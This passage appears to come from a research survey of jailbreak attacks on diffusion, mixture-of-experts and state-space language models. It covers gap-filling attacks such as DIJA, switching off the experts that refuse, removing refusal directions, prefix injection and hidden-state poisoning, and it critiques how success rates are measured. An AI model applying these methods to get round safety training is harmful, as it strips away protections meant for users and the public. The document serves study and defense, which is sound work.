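Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, pairing LLaDA with Llama 3 8B and Dream with Qwen2.5 7B. They searched for suffixes of four to eight tokens that would make the models answer trivia questions wrongly, so they tested accuracy, not refusal. Accuracy fell by at most 0.44 for Llama 3 and 0.25 for Qwen2.5, compared with 0.05 for Dream and not at all for LLaDA.

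The gradients on the diffusion models were at least as large as those on the ordinary ones, but their directions were inconsistent from one step to the next. Yadav and colleagues used only 50 questions and limit their claim to short suffixes and small budgets. A floor effect is also possible, because LLaDA answered 18.5% of the unaltered trivia questions correctly in their main test, compared with 54.5% for Llama 3. If the drops are in percentage points, LLaDA could not have fallen as far as Llama 3 did.

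The same study shows that comparing one pair of models is not enough to establish a benefit of diffusion. With ordinary typing errors in the questions, LLaDA lost relatively less accuracy than Llama 3 in about nine out of ten conditions, but Dream had no such advantage over Qwen2.5. The researchers therefore attribute the difference to the models' particular weights rather than to diffusion.

### Text with gaps to complete

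Diffusion models have a weakness of their own, because a user can give them text with gaps to fill. This is useful for editing a paragraph or completing a form. But the model fills the gaps to fit the surrounding text, so if that text belongs to a harmful answer, the model often completes the answer.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack called DIJA. On HarmBench, its stronger version succeeded on 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the model. The attack Gan and colleagues published in October 2026 succeeded on 61% to 77%. The increase was largest on Dream, where none of the older attacks in the table had exceeded 7% and the new one reached 76.5%.

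The reason lies in which parts of the text the model controls. For an input with fixed words and gaps, the probability of a completed text y is

P(y | input) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | input)

where the product covers only the gaps, and any text that changes a fixed word has a probability of zero. (This treats the gaps as if the model filled them all in one step.) The model can put whatever it likes into the gaps, but it cannot delete the sentences around them and write a refusal instead. Wen and colleagues add that filling many positions at once leaves less chance to notice partway through that an answer is becoming harmful.

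This is an example of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Ordinary left-to-right models have a narrower form of it when a prompt dictates their opening words. Supplied text can affect only what comes after it in these models, but a diffusion model can also use it to shape what comes before.

Judges that search for refusal phrases are nearly useless for this attack, because its format leaves little room for a refusal. On HarmBench, the stronger version of DIJA scored 98% to 99% under such a judge and 47% to 61% under a trained classifier. Scores also differed between two model-based judges. On JailbreakBench, the 2025 paper reports 81% to 88% for this version of DIJA, while the 2026 paper, which used another judge, reports 69% to 74%. The newer attack's 77% to 84% is therefore an improvement under the 2026 paper's judge, but no higher than the rates the 2025 paper reported for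 DIJA under a different one.

Simple defenses did little. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered the newer attack's success rate on HarmBench to between 69.5% and 72% on the three models tested, but raised it on JailbreakBench. Wen and colleagues had more success training models to refuse this kind of input, though they call the work preliminary. A company that hosts such a model could also reject text with gaps, but would then lose the editing features.

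### How much harm the model adds

A success rate means something different when the attacker has supplied part of the answer. The judge reads the completed text, which includes words that the model did not write. In a first experiment on LLaDA, Gan and colleagues took harmful answers, hid some of the words, and had the model restore them:

| Share of the answer hidden (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
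|---|---|
| 30 | 97.75 |
| 50 | 97.0 |
| 70 | 96.5 |
| 90 | 85.5 |

When 30% of a harmful answer is hidden, the attacker has already written most of it, and a judge might well flag it before the model adds anything. The last row is more worrying because the model produced nine tenths of the text. Even there, the visible words may reveal the answer's method and the order of its steps.

In the main experiments, the researchers hid about 80% of the answer and removed words that were harmful on their own. The answers came from Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B, two ordinary models that the researchers had already jailbroken. An attacker using this method already has the harmful answer before turning to the diffusion model, so the attack adds little danger unless the diffusion model contains more knowledge of the subject than the model that supplied the answer.

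LLaDA's success rate depended heavily on the source of the answers. It was 76% with answers from AutoDAN attacks on Mistral and 28.5% with answers from a different attack on Vicuna, although the rest of the procedure was the same. With 80% of the text hidden, changing the position of the visible words also changed the rate on HarmBench by 58 percentage points. Some of this variation must come from source attacks that failed and left nothing harmful to restore.

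A fairer measure would subtract what the attacker already had:

added harm = score of the completed text − score of the supplied text alone

Suppose a judge rates usefulness from 0 to 1, and the supplied fragments average 0.2 while the completed texts average 0.7. The model has then added 0.5. But if the complete source answers also averaged 0.7, the attacker has gained nothing by using the diffusion model. Gan and colleagues don't list scores for the source answers or the fragments, so their results show that safety training fails on such input but not how much an attacker would gain.

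This objection applies less to DIJA, which starts from the request alone and uses another language model to write an outline instead of a finished answer. The diffusion model must therefore supply more of the dangerous content, so DIJA's lower rates are arguably the more serious finding.

### An explanation in terms of energy

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, try to explain these attacks with a single picture, a landscape of possible replies with two basins, one safe and one harmful, separated by a barrier. In this picture, safety training shapes the landscape so that the reply to a harmful request normally starts on the safe side and stays there while the model fills it in.

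They define the safety energy gap at a given step as

ΔE = log [p(final reply is safe) / p(final reply is harmful)]

If a half-finished reply has a 95% chance of ending up safe, the gap is log 19, or about 2.9. At a 50% chance it is zero, and at 10% it is about −2.2. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible replies, so the researchers instead compare the probability of words typical of refusals with that of words typical of compliance at every masked position, and add the results.

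This sum helps explain why a few supplied words can have such a large effect. Suppose 100 positions are still masked and each contributes 0.5, for a total of 50. If an inserted word lowers each contribution by 0.6, the total falls to 100 × (0.5 − 0.6), or −10, which puts the reply in the harmful basin. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the word affects all positions equally. In a left-to-right model, the same word could affect only the positions after it.

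Bach and colleagues describe two ways around the barrier. An attack can disguise the starting state so that the model begins close to the barrier, as DIJA does, or it can interfere partway through and push a half-finished reply across. They also proved that crossing requires a minimum change in the model's predictions. This minimum grows with the square of the barrier's height, so doubling the height quadruples it.

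The measurements fit this explanation fairly well. Before LLaDA generated any text, the gap between the two sets of words separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.86 (another table in the paper gives 0.94). For DIJA the AUROC was 0.23, so the disguise tended to make harmful requests look safer than harmless ones. The gap stayed positive while the model refused plain harmful requests, but under DIJA it started near zero and fell.

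But the picture is partly true by definition, because the harmful basin is the set of harmful replies and every successful jailbreak must end up in it. Bach and colleagues tested the more informative claim, that attacks leave measurable signs either at the start or along the way, only on variations of known attacks. They leave attacks optimized against their measurements to future work.

Reply length also seems to matter, an effect peculiar to models that fix it in advance. Wen and colleagues give only one example, a sensitive question that LLaDA-1.5 refused when the reply was short and answered when it was long. Bach and colleagues found something similar on LLaDA. At a fixed false-alarm rate, they could identify 82% of plain harmful requests from their measurements with 64-token replies and 32% with 512-token replies. They think the tendency to refuse is spread more thinly over a longer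 reply.

Part of the explanation also applies to ordinary models, because safety training appears to protect mainly the start of the process in both designs. Earlier research found that in ordinary models it acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. In diffusion models, it seems to act mostly on the fully masked starting state and to leave the later steps poorly guarded. The intermediate measurements don't carry over to ordinary models, because those models write each token once and never return to it. Bach and colleagues see being able to watch a reply take shape as a safety advantage of diffusion models.

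### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token, such as 2 out of 64. This reduces the computation a large model needs, but the ability to refuse could end up in only a few experts. In *Large Language Lobotomy*, Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) found that switching off selected experts raised the average attack success rate on eight open models from 7.3% to 70.4%, usually with fewer than 20% of the experts in a layer disabled. This attack requires access to the weights, and the result does not show whether a prompt could have the same effect.

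Such models have been included in prompt tests, but those tests were not designed to study the architecture. One of the eight, gpt-oss-20b, resisted Icaro Lab's benchmark verse better than the average model in that study. Among diffusion models, Bach and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts version of LLaDA refused 99% of plain harmful requests, while the three models without experts refused 60% to 80%. Neither result comes from comparing models with the same training, so the developers' safety data could explain both.

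### State-space and hybrid models

A transformer can look back at any earlier token. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the hidden state, and updates it with each new token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the new token, h is the hidden state, Aₜ controls how much of the old state to keep, and Bₜ controls how much of the new token to add. Both Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the token. If A were a single number and stayed at 0.9, about 35% of a token's contribution would remain after ten steps. If it were 0.1 for six tokens in a row, only a millionth would remain.

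A state-space model might lose a safety instruction it read earlier, or it might represent refusal in a form that attacks on transformers don't affect. Hybrid models, which combine state-space layers with attention, could recover some of the lost information by attending to earlier text.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, took the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B and rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. Removing this direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the share of plain harmful requests it answered from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised the share to 41.5%, and removing a random direction did not raise it (9.0%).

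Chang and colleagues had found that a similar rotation works between transformers from different pretraining runs, and here it works between two designs that handle earlier text in completely different ways. The result was less clear for RWKV-6, a recurrent model with another kind of running summary. Removing the direction raised the rate from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised it, to 32.3%. In the hybrid Zamba2, removing the direction in the state-space layers raised the rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, while removing it in the attention layers raised the rate only to 16.7%.

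These experiments required the weights, but Bosco and Srinivasan also tried published prompts on the models without any added defense. Prefix injection, which pushes the model to begin its reply by agreeing, gave these success rates in percent:

| Model | Design | Plain request | Prefix injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | 3.0 | 47.5 |
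| Zamba2 7B | Hybrid | 8.9 | 31.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | 26.5 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 2.5 | 25.0 |

The attack worked on all five models, and the two transformers had the highest and lowest success rates. The table provides no evidence that a state-space model's design makes it safer or more vulnerable. On Falcon-Mamba, a role-play prompt succeeded 81.5% of the time and a fictional setting 87.0%, so state-space models are open to familiar attacks.

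GCG suffixes made for each request succeeded 22% of the time on Falcon-Mamba and 41% on Mistral. But Mistral also answered more requests without a suffix, and the suffixes raised the rate by similar amounts, roughly 12 points on Falcon-Mamba and 15 on Mistral.

These numbers are rough. The RWKV-6 rate for prefix injection comes from 40 requests, which gives a Wilson interval of about 33% to 63%. The prefix-injection replies were only 64 tokens long, enough to show that a model had begun to comply but often not whether the answer would be useful. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies and put the rate on Falcon-Mamba at 98%, while a second judge put it at 78%.

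Few other studies have tested Mamba-type models with adversarial prompts. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tested a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on JailbreakBench, but that model had no safety training and so had not learned to refuse anything. In January 2026, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester found in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that the closest earlier work on robustness had not considered adversarial prompts.

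Their own study concerns the first possibility, that a model might lose what it has read. They showed that certain short phrases can overwrite much of Mamba's hidden state. In the test, a model read a scientific abstract, then one of seven such phrases, then six other abstracts, before answering true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Five of the seven phrases significantly reduced Mamba's accuracy, by 5 to 8 percentage points from about 62%.

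The comparison model was Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. Its accuracy didn't fall, but it had started at about 52%, barely better than guessing. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added a stronger transformer, which scored close to 100% with and without the phrases. A low starting score can't explain that result, but this model had also received instruction training that Mamba lacked. The seven phrases didn't affect Jamba, a large hybrid, either.

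Jamba did become more vulnerable to prompt injection when similar phrases came before the injected instruction. The success rate rose from 49% to 74%, while it rose from 40% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 27% to 17% for Llama 3.3 70B. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness specific to state-space layers. But one type of phrase, used alone, multiplied the success rate by about 1.46 on both Jamba and Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such layers. The phrases also resemble ordinary prompt injections, so they may work partly because the model follows them as instructions, not because they erase its memory.

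None of these experiments tested whether forgetting makes a state-space model fail to refuse. Mamba and Pythia would be a good pair for this test because they match in size and training text. Neither has had safety training, so researchers would first have to train both on the same examples of refusal.
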